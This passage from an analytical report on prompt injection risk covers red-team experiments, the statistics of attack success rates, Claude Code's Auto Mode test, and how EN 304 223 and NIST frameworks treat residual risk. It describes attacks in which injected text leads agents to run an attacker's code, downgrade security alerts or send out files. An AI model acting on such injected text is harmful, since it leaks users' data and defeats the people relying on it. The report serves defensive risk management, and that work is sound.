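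Independent attacks are hard to generate. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection, then attacked both versions with methods that were not in their training data. The most effective attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 of 40 against the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen them as known weak spots, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. They think this is because a tool tends to find one trick and reword it thousands of times. Different wordings of the same trick add little evidence, whether the attacks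 succeed or fail.

The same problem affects a test Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that runs an automatic safety check instead of asking the user for approval. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on that rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario nearly always gave the same result, the test would amount to about 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%.

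Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then devised a new attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. It led the agent to run the attacker's code through ordinary problem-solving, without giving it any harmful instruction. This result is consistent with the confidence limit, which applies only to attacks like those in the test. Testers cannot randomly sample attacks that have not been invented yet. Even if one rejects NIST's proof that guardrails cannot be complete, a run of failed attacks cannot establish that no successful attack exists.

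### Expected loss for the email assistant

If the company receives 2,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, as before, it faces 73 attacks a year. The losses per successful attack are again assumptions.

| Assistant | Success rate per attack | Loss per success | Expected successes a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can search files and send mail | 1% | £50,000 | 0.73 | £36,500 |
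| Same access, more robust model | 0.2% | £50,000 | 0.146 | £7,300 |
| Can only summarise mail | 5% | £500 | 3.65 | £1,825 |

Attacks succeed 25 times as often against the summarising assistant as against the more robust model with full access, but the assistant's expected loss is a quarter as large. A company that compared only success rates would choose the model with the higher expected loss.

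The expected number of successes is n × p even when the attempts are dependent, as long as p is the average success rate for the attacks that actually arrive. The formula for the chance of at least one success, however, assumes that the attempts are independent. If 73 unrelated senders each try once and learn nothing from each other, it gives about a 52% chance a year at a success rate of 1% and about 14% at 0.2%. Neither figure applies if one person sends all 73 emails and adjusts each based on the result of the last. For some losses the first success matters most, because a thief who already has the whole customer list gains little by stealing it again.

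In the risk register, the company could add a range of attack success rates to the test results, with the number of attempts behind each and whether the attackers adapted. It should also estimate the loss at a 50% success rate, since a new attack could raise the rate that high overnight. At that rate, the company would lose about £1.8 million a year with the full-access assistant and about £18,000 with the summarising one. If it could not bear a £1.8 million loss, it has a reason to remove permissions whether or not it trusts any benchmark.

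### Falling rates and new attacks

Developers present the falling rates as progress. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing that a well-aligned model, detection probes and Auto Mode together reduce the attack success rate to "~0". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites zero successes across 129 browser scenarios, but also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, zero successes is compatible with a vulnerability in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

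Critics reply that the success rate of known attacks predicts little about the success rate of new ones. Heaton complains that readers mistake a narrow claim for a broad one, though he does not accuse the testers of dishonesty. PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks rely on old attacks that no longer work on leading models. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high attack success rates, as developers have in low ones, but OpenAI has also retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

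The developers do have some evidence that defences can resist persistent attackers. The researchers who ran the PISmith and RL-Hammer experiment also built PIPETTE, a training system that rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries exploited at most 10% of the 40 known weak spots on the three models tested this way. The 10% figure is more than 20 times the off-the-shelf rate, but far below the success rate Nasr and colleagues achieved against the earlier defences. The two studies used different models and attackers, so this last comparison is only suggestive.

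On this evidence, attack success rates have fallen, but the improvement is narrower than the word "solved" implies. If 2% of a set of attacks succeed against one model and 94% against another, a buyer has good reason to prefer the first. Old attacks are still worth stopping because anyone can copy them. But a 2% rate on a benchmark is weak evidence of a 2% rate in deployment, so published rates are more useful for choosing between models than for estimating the likelihood of a successful attack.

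### Penetration tests and operational objectives

In a conventional penetration test, an organisation authorises specialists to break into its systems and show what an attacker could do. They usually demonstrate success by gaining access they should not have, for example by taking over an administrator's account or copying a database. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this criterion misses attacks that leave every account and server intact.

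Their example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts and recommends how serious each one is. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident, so no analyst sees the incident. The centre has failed at its job even though the attacker has stolen no password and altered no database.

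Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting a test as a penetration when an attacker can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that violates an operational objective, meaning an outcome the system exists to deliver. The testers must state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and can do, and must observe the behaviour that caused the failure. An ordinary model error does not count, but breaking into a server does if it leads to such a failure, so the proposal extends conventional testing without replacing it. Because a model may respond differently each time, the test report should give a success rate or the conditions for reproducing the result. It should also state the attacker's capabilities, the entry point, the objective affected, the operational impact and a recommended remedy.

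The proposal would cover Rehberger's attack on Claude Code even if somebody objected that it contained no injected instruction, since the user certainly did not want the agent to run a stranger's code. However, "accurate triage" is too vague to test without a threshold for failure. Testers would also need a comparison run without the hostile content, because an assistant that misjudges one alert in 50 on a normal day will sometimes fail during a test for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the method with a constructed example, so we don't yet know how well different testers would agree on a real product.

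For the email assistant, the company might set two objectives: customer files reach only people entitled to them, and staff see every urgent complaint the same day. An outsider's email that makes the assistant leave an urgent complaint out of its summary would violate the second objective, even if no files were moved. The testers could report that an attacker who can only send email achieved this in, for example, six of 40 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts at each, using four distinct techniques. They could also name the version of the model they tested, state that its safeguards were on, and report that the assistant omitted no complaints when they ran the same mail without the attack. The head of department could then decide whether staff should keep relying on the summaries or check the inbox themselves.

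## The European standard EN 304 223

ISO's standards leave a company to decide what to do once tests show how often attacks on its email assistant succeed. EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI systems, is more specific. It assigns duties to the firms that make AI systems and the firms that run them, including duties about threats that nobody can remove. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It applies to all kinds of AI systems, including generative AI, except those that academics build only for research.

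### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as British government guidance. In November 2023 the NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code of practice on them and asked for comments between May and August 2024. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 replies, mostly from organisations. About 80% supported the proposal, and support for each of the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, is voluntary.

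When DSIT (2025) published the code on 31 January 2025, it announced that it would submit the text to ETSI's committee on securing AI as the basis for a global standard, and would later update the code to match the result. ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 "trackable" principles, the latter corresponding to the numbered provisions. A guide with worked examples, TR 104 128, followed in May. The guide also has British origins. According to NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, John Sotiropoulos of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, led the work, and British government bodies reviewed it.

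From September to December 2025, ETSI put its April specification through the approval procedure for European Standards. The wording of the provisions on remaining risk did not change. Once the document became a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

### Principles and duties

ETSI divides the duties among three main groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data that the system needs, and set the policies for how that data is used. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

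| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | All three |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three |
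| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | All three |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | None named; most provisions address operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
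| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means those affected indirectly. Both groups mainly receive information and help.

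In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but the provisions cover it only through general terms such as "adversarial attack". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to use specially crafted inputs to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes.

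### The provisions on remaining risk

Four provisions deal with risk that controls do not remove.

| Provision | Addressed to | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators | Shall | Apply controls to the risks found, weighing cost among other considerations, in line with corporate risk tolerance |
| 5.1.3-2, first sentence | Developers, by implication | Shall | Tell operators about threats that developers cannot resolve |
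| 5.1.3-2, second sentence | Operators | Shall | Pass this information on to end-users |
| 5.1.3-2, third sentence | Both, by implication | Should | Describe the risks in detail, with their potential impacts and recommended actions |
| 5.1.3-4, first sentence | Developers, operators | Should | Continuously monitor and review their infrastructure according to risk appetite |
| 5.1.3-4, second sentence | Nobody | Neither | A higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after controls |
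| 5.4.1-1.1 | Developers | Shall | Have mechanisms and contingency plans for security risks, particularly where they cannot provide updates |

The first of these provisions requires controls but sets no minimum. Suppose a safeguard for the email assistant costs £20,000 a year and cuts the success rate of attacks from 1% to 0.2%. On the earlier assumptions of 73 attacks a year and £50,000 per success, it reduces the expected loss by £29,200 a year, so it is worth buying. But if four-fifths of each loss falls on customers, the company saves only £5,840, which is less than the safeguard costs. The provision allows the company to count its customers' losses, but it refers to the company's own risk tolerance.

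No provision of EN 304 223 requires a named person to accept the residual risk. ISO/IEC 27001 does, and ETSI lists it as a useful reference for principle 3, but an organisation can conform to EN 304 223 without following ISO/IEC 27001. The company with the email assistant would need both standards to get a list of AI-specific duties and a requirement that a risk owner accept that risk.

Provision 5.1.3-2 depends on someone concluding that developers "cannot" resolve a threat, and that will usually be the developer, since it knows the model best. The developer could understate the problem by treating a threat as resolved when attacks very rarely succeed. A developer whose tests recorded no successful attacks might sincerely believe it had nothing to report. A developer can also meet the requirement with one sentence stating that its product may be vulnerable to prompt injection, because the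 standard only recommends providing the detail an operator needs.

The statement in 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" is unusually frank for a standard, but nobody can conform to it or breach it. ETSI doesn't say what the risk is higher than, presumably that of ordinary software, or even roughly how much higher it is. It also refers to risk appetite here and to risk tolerance in 5.1.3-1.3 without defining either.

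The requirement for contingency plans in 5.4.1-1.1 is broad enough to cover prompt injection, which no developer has fully patched. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) illustrates the requirement only with old software, such as a chatbot tied to a customer database that the owner cannot upgrade. The remedies it suggests also apply to prompt injection. They include rate limits, separation from other networks, closer logging and sandboxing, all of which can reduce the harm while the weakness remains.

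### Testing whether a system can withstand attack

Under provision 5.1.2-2, developers and operators "shall" ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. This makes more sense as a duty to limit what a successful attack can do than as a duty to prevent every attack from succeeding. No assistant built on a current language model could meet the stricter duty, which would also contradict the statement that a higher level of risk will remain. A system can withstand its own failure only by coping with it, so for that item at least, "withstand" cannot mean "prevent".

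ETSI's guide mostly supports this reading. It explains the provision by noting that organisations do not always prevent breaches and must plan for compromise. But its chatbot example recommends input validation to prevent prompt injection. Validation works for an order-number field, but not for the assistant, which has to accept any email a stranger might write.

ETSI also doesn't specify which attacks an assessor should try, how many attempts to make or what success rate to allow. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same product if one used a static test and the other an adaptive attacker, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show.

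ETSI faced a similar problem with its security standard for consumer devices connected to the internet, which describes outcomes and lets manufacturers choose the methods. As Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains, ETSI supplemented it with TS 103 701, a specification for assessing products that Germany's federal security office credits with making test results comparable. The consumer device standard is aimed at elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as guessable passwords. An assessor can check whether a device ships with a guessable password, but there is no equivalent yes-or-no check of a model for prompt injection.

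The equivalent document for AI is TS 104 216, which ETSI describes in the introduction to EN 304 223 as guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions. But in January 2026 *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development, so the standard came out before its assessment method. The guide does not provide one either, since ETSI put the verification of conformity outside its scope.

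In January, ETSI (2026) presented another specification, TS 104 008, as a method for automated, continuous assessment, because a single audit is no longer enough for systems that change through updates and retraining. Frequent testing would help with a model whose behaviour changes from month to month, but an assessor would still need to know what counts as a pass.

Some parts of 5.1.2-2 are easier to check. The guide recommends that developers document each control at the design stage and link it to specific test cases, and an assessor can inspect those records. An assessor can also assume that an attacker already controls the model's output and test the software around it. If the email assistant may send only to approved addresses, the assessor can instruct it to email another address and see whether the mail server refuses. The result doesn't depend on finding a prompt that fools the model.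 Conformity on this basis would mean that the company had chosen reasonable limits and that they worked. An assessor can establish this, although a reader might expect more from the word "withstand".

### The NCSC's advice

David C published his NCSC post on prompt injection on 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted the standard, and aligned its practical advice with the April specification. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks because they cannot expect to eliminate them. Developers, security teams and risk owners all need to know this, and he notes that some training courses on building AI systems still omit prompt injection.

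He recommends that designers rely more on deterministic safeguards than on attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. These safeguards are rules in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to search a company's files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email should not have it either. The rule is easy to check, but applied strictly it would stop the assistant from looking up a customer's order to answer the customer's question, unless the company first verified who was writing.

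Techniques that mark outside text as data can make attacks harder, and David C considers them worth using. However, he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. ETSI's guide is less cautious. To illustrate the provision on remaining risk, it describes an organisation that learns of a new wave of injection attacks and builds its own guardrails to detect and block them.

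David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. An attacker who practises on a rented copy of the same model would leave fewer of these traces. Full logging also conflicts with the guide, which advises chatbot operators, because of data protection law, not to log full prompts and responses unless they anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting. A company could keep full records of tool calls and recipients, but store message contents only briefly and restrict access to them more tightly.

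Provision 5.1.2-1 comes closest to David C's doubts about using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Developers or operators "shall" assess the business need, the security risks and the possible mitigations when they decide whether to create an AI system. The guide suggests considering a specialised algorithm instead of a language model for a simple task such as sentiment analysis. The standard requires the assessment but no particular outcome, so a company may find the risk severe and still create the system.

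### The email assistant under the standard

The company that runs the assistant is an operator. If its own engineers wrote the assistant's instructions and connected the model to the mail server, it is probably a developer too, because ETSI's definition includes adapting a system. It would then have to meet both sets of duties and share responsibility for prompt injection with the model maker.

The company should start by getting the model maker's account of unresolved threats. Under provision 5.2.5-3, developers "should" share their test findings with operators, but they can conform without doing so. A buyer who wants to know the attack success rates, the number of attempts behind them and the safeguards in use would therefore be wise to ask for this information in the contract.

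The next step is to rate the risk. In ETSI's example, indirect prompt injection and bias are high risks for a recruitment chatbot and low risks for one that summarises internal documents. The email assistant should also be rated high, because strangers supply its input and it can act on what it reads. The low rating holds only while outsiders cannot get text into the internal documents, and an employee who saves an email attachment to a shared folder may be adding an attacker's text to them.

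The most useful requirement for the assistant is probably 5.1.2-6, under which developers and operators "shall" grant an AI system only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of each. The guide warns that an attacker can coerce the system, so the assessment should cover every possible state of the model, including those the designers did not intend. It suggests listing all the connections and permissions, asking a security specialist what harm they could do with them, and considering what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order. For the assistant, the dangerous sequence is a file search followed by an outgoing message. The company could allow either action alone but require approval for the two together.

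If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures to support that oversight. The guide accepts that staff may override an action afterwards if its impact is low or moderate, such as booking an appointment they can cancel, but recommends approval in advance if the risk is high. Emails need approval before sending because they cannot be reliably recalled. The guide also warns against designs that condition people to click the approve button. A reviewer who had to approve all 100 messages in the earlier example every day would soon stop reading them, but one person could properly read the nine that the allow-list held back.

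Operators "shall" also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. For prompt injection, ETSI gives the example of switching off automated responses while the operator restores the system. The company can record its conditions for shutting down the assistant in this plan, and it has a reason to rehearse the shutdown so that staff can handle the mail themselves.

EN 304 223 has weaker provisions for model updates. It recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators evaluate changes, for example through early access or versioned interfaces. A versioned interface would let the company stay on the model it has tested until it has tested the next one. Because these are only recommendations, the company again depends on its contract for these measures.

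### Warning end-users

Under 5.1.3-2, the last people to be warned are the end-users, who in the email assistant's case are the company's staff. They cannot retrain the model or change its permissions. The attacker's instructions may be in text they never see, and the assistant can act on them before anyone opens the message. A general warning would do little to help, and people who see the same notice every day tend to ignore it. The company could also use the notice to shift blame onto an employee who trusted a false summary.

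Customers are less protected. They may lose confidential information without ever using the assistant, which probably makes them affected entities, and the duty to warn does not cover them. Developers and operators "should" support affected entities during and after an incident, but this is only a recommendation.

The best reply is that ETSI intends the warning to accompany controls, not replace them. An operator that has warned its staff must still limit permissions and apply controls to the risks it has found. The first step in the chain, the developer's warning to the operator, is also useful in itself because the operator can redesign its system in response. Without that warning, the operator's risk owner could hardly make the informed decision that ISO/IEC 27005 means by acceptance. Written warnings also create a record. If a developer has described a threat as unresolved, both the developer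 and any operator that received the description will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

This reply is convincing for the step from developer to operator, but for end-users it holds only when the warning includes something they can do. "AI can make mistakes" gives an employee no reason to act differently on a particular email. The company could instead write: "A hidden instruction in an outside email can make the summary leave out or invent information. Open the original before you pay an invoice, change bank details or release a file, and report any summary that doesn't match." An employee who follows this can prevent some losses. However, no warning would let the employee stop the assistant from sending out a file on its own, so the company has to address that risk by limiting the assistant's permissions.

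### Adoption in 2026

Some national bodies acted before ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January 2026. Estonia's catalogue lists ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as valid from 31 December 2025 and does not link it to any directive or regulation. Slovenia published ETSI's standard (2026) as a national standard on 6 January. In the UK, techUK reported that the government would soon update its code of practice to match the standard, and that DSIT was trying to broaden adoption across industry.

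National publication of the standard is weak evidence that companies use it, because ETSI's timetable called for publication whether or not any company planned to apply it. Demand from buyers would be stronger evidence. Under provision 5.1.2-7, organisations that choose an outside provider "should" ensure that it follows the standard, and the guide suggests asking model and cloud suppliers for evidence. Without a common method of assessment, a supplier can interpret the provisions in its own way, and a buyer would have to ask what the supplier took "withstand" to mean.

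## NIST's frameworks and control catalogues

ETSI put its requirements for AI security into one standard, whereas NIST in the United States has spread its advice over a general framework for AI risk, a cybersecurity profile, a catalogue of controls and a taxonomy of attacks. Nearly all of it is voluntary for private companies, and several of the parts written for AI were still drafts in late 2026. These documents help an organisation record and review residual risk more than they help it decide how much to accept.

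### How the documents fit together

The broadest document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0), which NIST published in January 2023. It covers security alongside safety, privacy and fairness, and divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For cybersecurity, it refers readers to other NIST publications, including the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). Version 2.0 of the CSF lists 106 outcomes for a security programme and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them.

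The CSF outcomes apply to any computer system. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the outcomes one by one, add considerations for AI where they found any, and propose priorities.

SP 800-53 is more detailed. It catalogues specific security and privacy controls, each with a code such as AC-06. Federal agencies must select controls from it, and companies may choose to. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. NIST (2026) circulated an outline of its first overlay for AI at a workshop in January 2026, as part of its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. To decide which controls an overlay needs, NIST starts from the attacks that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) names and classifies.

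An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST therefore renamed COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. It did not change documents it had already issued, so the same project may appear under both names.

| Document | What it provides | How it deals with remaining risk | Status in late 2026 |
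|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | General outcomes for managing AI risk | Organisations document it | Published in 2023; NIST announced a revision |
| Cyber AI Profile | AI considerations and priorities for CSF outcomes | Organisations add AI to their statements of risk appetite and tolerance | Preliminary draft; NIST reviewing comments |
| Control overlays | SP 800-53 controls adapted to AI | Organisations set thresholds for deployment | Outline of one overlay |
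| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Names for attacks and mitigations | Methods for managing the consequences of attacks | 2025 edition; draft successor open for comment until 18 December |

### Residual risk in the AI RMF

Under outcome MANAGE 1.4, an organisation documents the "negative residual risks" that an AI system poses to downstream acquirers and end-users. For the email assistant, the model's developer would do this for the company that buys the model, and the company would do it for its staff. ETSI's duty to pass on warnings follows the same chain. However, MANAGE 1.4 covers only documentation, and it leaves out customers whose files the assistant might leak, because they are neither acquirers nor end-users. The framework's explanatory text does say that residual risk affects individuals and communities beyond the users.

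MANAGE 1.4 defines these residual risks as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which doesn't fit prompt injection well. If filters cut the success rate of attacks from 5% to 1%, the company has mitigated the risk but still needs to record the remaining 1%. Adding risks together also requires a common unit, and there is no obvious one for a leaked file and an overlooked complaint. The company would do better to list each remaining risk separately, with any evidence of its size.

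When that evidence is limited, another outcome, MEASURE 1.1, is useful because it calls for organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The company could therefore leave the likelihood field in its risk register without a number and explain why.

For risks that are too high, the AI RMF goes further than ISO 31000's advice to record them and keep them under review. It advises an organisation to stop development and deployment safely until it can manage the risk sufficiently. The framework's examples are extreme, such as severe harm that is already occurring or a catastrophic risk. An assistant that might leak some customer files every few years falls well short of these, so the decision depends on the company's own risk tolerance, which the AI RMF explicitly does not prescribe.

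NIST is likely to change some of this text. Megas and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the agency was revising the AI RMF under the federal AI Action Plan, and left the framework out of their references until the new version is ready.

### Risk tolerance in the Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues describe three focus areas in the Profile. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in its cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers protecting it against attackers who use AI. The Profile gives each outcome a priority in each area, where 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which the draft distinguishes from low priority.

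The outcome most closely related to residual risk is GV.RM-02, under which an organisation establishes, communicates and maintains statements of its risk appetite and risk tolerance. Under the general consideration for AI, organisations need to re-evaluate their tolerance frequently because both threats and defences keep changing.

| Focus area | Priority | Consideration for GV.RM-02 |
|---|---|---|
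| Secure | 2 | Add AI-specific risks to the formal statements and update them regularly |
| Defend | 2 | The same |
| Thwart | 1 | AI-enabled attacks may require new recommendations on tolerance |

The company with the email assistant would start with the "Secure" row. Suppose its current statement allows no more than two hours of email downtime a month. That limit does not cover an assistant that sends files to a stranger without causing any downtime, so the company would need to add a limit on disclosure. The Profile also calls for regular review of the limit, but does not specify how often to review it or how to choose the figure.

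GV.RM-02 also points to PM-09, the SP 800-53 control on risk management strategy. Under PM-09, an organisation writes a strategy that includes its risk tolerance and its methods for assessing risk. Like the CSF and the Profile, the control catalogue therefore leaves the organisation to decide what that tolerance should be.

The priorities are also open to question. In the "Secure" area, Megas and colleagues assign priority 1 to two outcomes that involve telling people what an AI system is for and where it fails, but only priority 2 to deciding how much risk to bear. Staff do need to know the email assistant's limits, but the decision about risk tolerance should come first because it determines whether the assistant gets access to the files at all. Megas and colleagues describe setting priorities as subjective and expect organisations using the Profile to adjust them.

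The draft also acknowledges that some weaknesses will persist. It says AI vulnerabilities can be hard to mitigate because some are inherent in the model, its training data or the machine-learning infrastructure. Its discussion of risk tolerance includes no separate procedure for these inherent weaknesses, so it gives the same advice for prompt injection as for a fault that a supplier will soon repair.

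Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The mitigations, priorities and format may change before the final version.

### The attack taxonomies

A taxonomy of attacks gives developers, testers and buyers common names for them. Without one, a supplier might report strong "jailbreak resistance" after testing only forbidden requests typed by users, and a buyer could assume the claim also covers instructions hidden in emails.

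*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea, Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It was released as a draft on 9 November 2026 and is numbered SP 2400-102. It succeeds AI 100-2, which Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025. Applied to the email assistant, the classification provides most of the threat model a penetration tester would need: the system is a generative model in everyday use, and the attacker wants confidential files, can supply text that the model reads, and need not know anything about its internals.

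The main addition is attacks on agents. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on these attacks and indexes them separately so that other documents can refer to a particular one. This matters for the email assistant because the same hidden instruction that can produce a false answer in a chatbot without tools can, in an agent, also start a file search and send out the results.

The draft describes ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences. Managing consequences is more important when a weakness has no complete fix, since a company can plan for the loss of a customer file without knowing the wording of the attack that will cause it. But a taxonomy can only classify such measures, so a risk owner can't use it to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

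### Least privilege in an overlay

Control AC-06, Least Privilege, is an example of what an overlay adds to SP 800-53. The original control requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. NIST keeps this requirement and adds a discussion for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. Under this discussion, the organisation identifies the minimum access rights for people, services, models and data pipelines. It considers giving each training pipeline, monitoring agent and service that runs the model its own identity instead of a shared account, and limiting each service account to particular data, model files and computing resources. It also expects access needs to change over the system's life.

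Each overlay entry lists the attacks it addresses by taxonomy code. The two codes for AC-06 stand for model poisoning and data poisoning, so its main purpose here is to stop people and programs from tampering with the model. The email assistant also needs least privilege to limit what the model can do after an attacker has deceived it. The entry's discussion applies to AI agents too, so the company can still use it. The company could give the assistant its own account, let that account search the customer-service folder but not the rest of the company's files, and restrict the addresses it can send mail to.

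The entry for SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, would transfer less well. NIST suggests that software check incoming data for system commands, much as defenders identify SQL injection attempts. This works for the outline's first use case, a model that uses sensor data to predict when machines will fail, because sensor data has a fixed format. The second is a system that reads CVs to predict which candidates will succeed. If a company built that system on a language model, a candidate could hide an instruction in ordinary English in a CV, and a check for system commands would miss it. David C uses almost the same example in his warning against treating prompt injection like SQL injection.

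The outline works through 11 controls as examples. NIST adds discussion to each but leaves its wording unchanged. Six are outside the baseline of controls that NIST assumes the organisation already has, so the overlay goes beyond an ordinary security programme. For RA-05, which covers looking for vulnerabilities, NIST also specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets. A similar rule would help with the assistant's review date, provided the developer announces its updates.

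SA-15(01), on quality metrics, comes closest to setting a limit on residual risk. An organisation can define an acceptable level of resilience against known types of attack, and NIST does not expect it to deploy a model that falls short. But the organisation chooses both the test and the pass mark, and GPT-5 Mini would have passed a static test.

None of this is yet an overlay for an email assistant. NIST plans separate volumes on generative AI and agents, and the assistant would probably need both. The agency first aimed to issue a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target for the first two volumes to the end of June 2026. Its October update still listed the January outline as the newest document. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It will not require organisations to use the overlays.

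MITRE, whose staff helped to write the Cyber AI Profile, is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Its *SAFE-AI* (2025) is an alternative that starts from threats in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, and matches them with controls from SP 800-53. It considers a system's surroundings, platform, model and data separately, and discusses residual risk alongside the controls.

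That pairing guards against a common misreading of control lists. A company could list least privilege, output filtering and monitoring beside "prompt injection", mark all three as complete and conclude that it had dealt with the threat. An entry for the remaining risk would require the company to record that a deceived assistant can still send a customer's file to an approved but wrong address. SAFE-AI does not specify whether the company should accept that risk.

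### A risk budget for the email assistant

In 2025 Vassilev advised organisations to set a "risk budget" for AI and to plan their recovery from attacks. A risk budget limits how much loss an organisation will bear over a given period, so setting one requires figures.

Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of up to £10,000 a year from attacks on the assistant, including losses to its customers. With the earlier figures of 73 attacks a year, a 1% success rate and £50,000 per success, the expected loss is £36,500 a year, far above that limit. The more robust model would bring it down to £7,300, which is within the limit.

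The company could reach the same figure by limiting the damage from each attack. If each leaked file costs £500, a loss of £50,000 corresponds to 100 files. A rule in ordinary software could prevent the assistant from retrieving more than 20 files per email, which would reduce the loss per successful attack to £10,000 and the expected annual loss with the original model to £7,300. The limit would also protect the company better against a new attack. If the success rate rose to 50%, the expected annual loss would be £365,000 with the limit and about £1.8 million with the more robust model alone.

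Neither figure is within budget, which is where recovery comes in. Seventy-three attacks a year is one every five days. At a 50% success rate and £10,000 per success, each day that the assistant keeps running costs an expected £1,000. The company would use up its annual budget in ten days, or in two days without the limit on files. News of a working attack would probably bring more attempts and shorten both periods. A budget for the assistant might therefore contain these entries:

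| Item | Limit | Action at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, including customers' losses | £10,000 a year | Remove permissions or change the model |
| Files retrieved for one email | 20 | Software refuses further searches |
| Attack success rate in adaptive tests | 1% | Withdraw the right to send mail until a new test |
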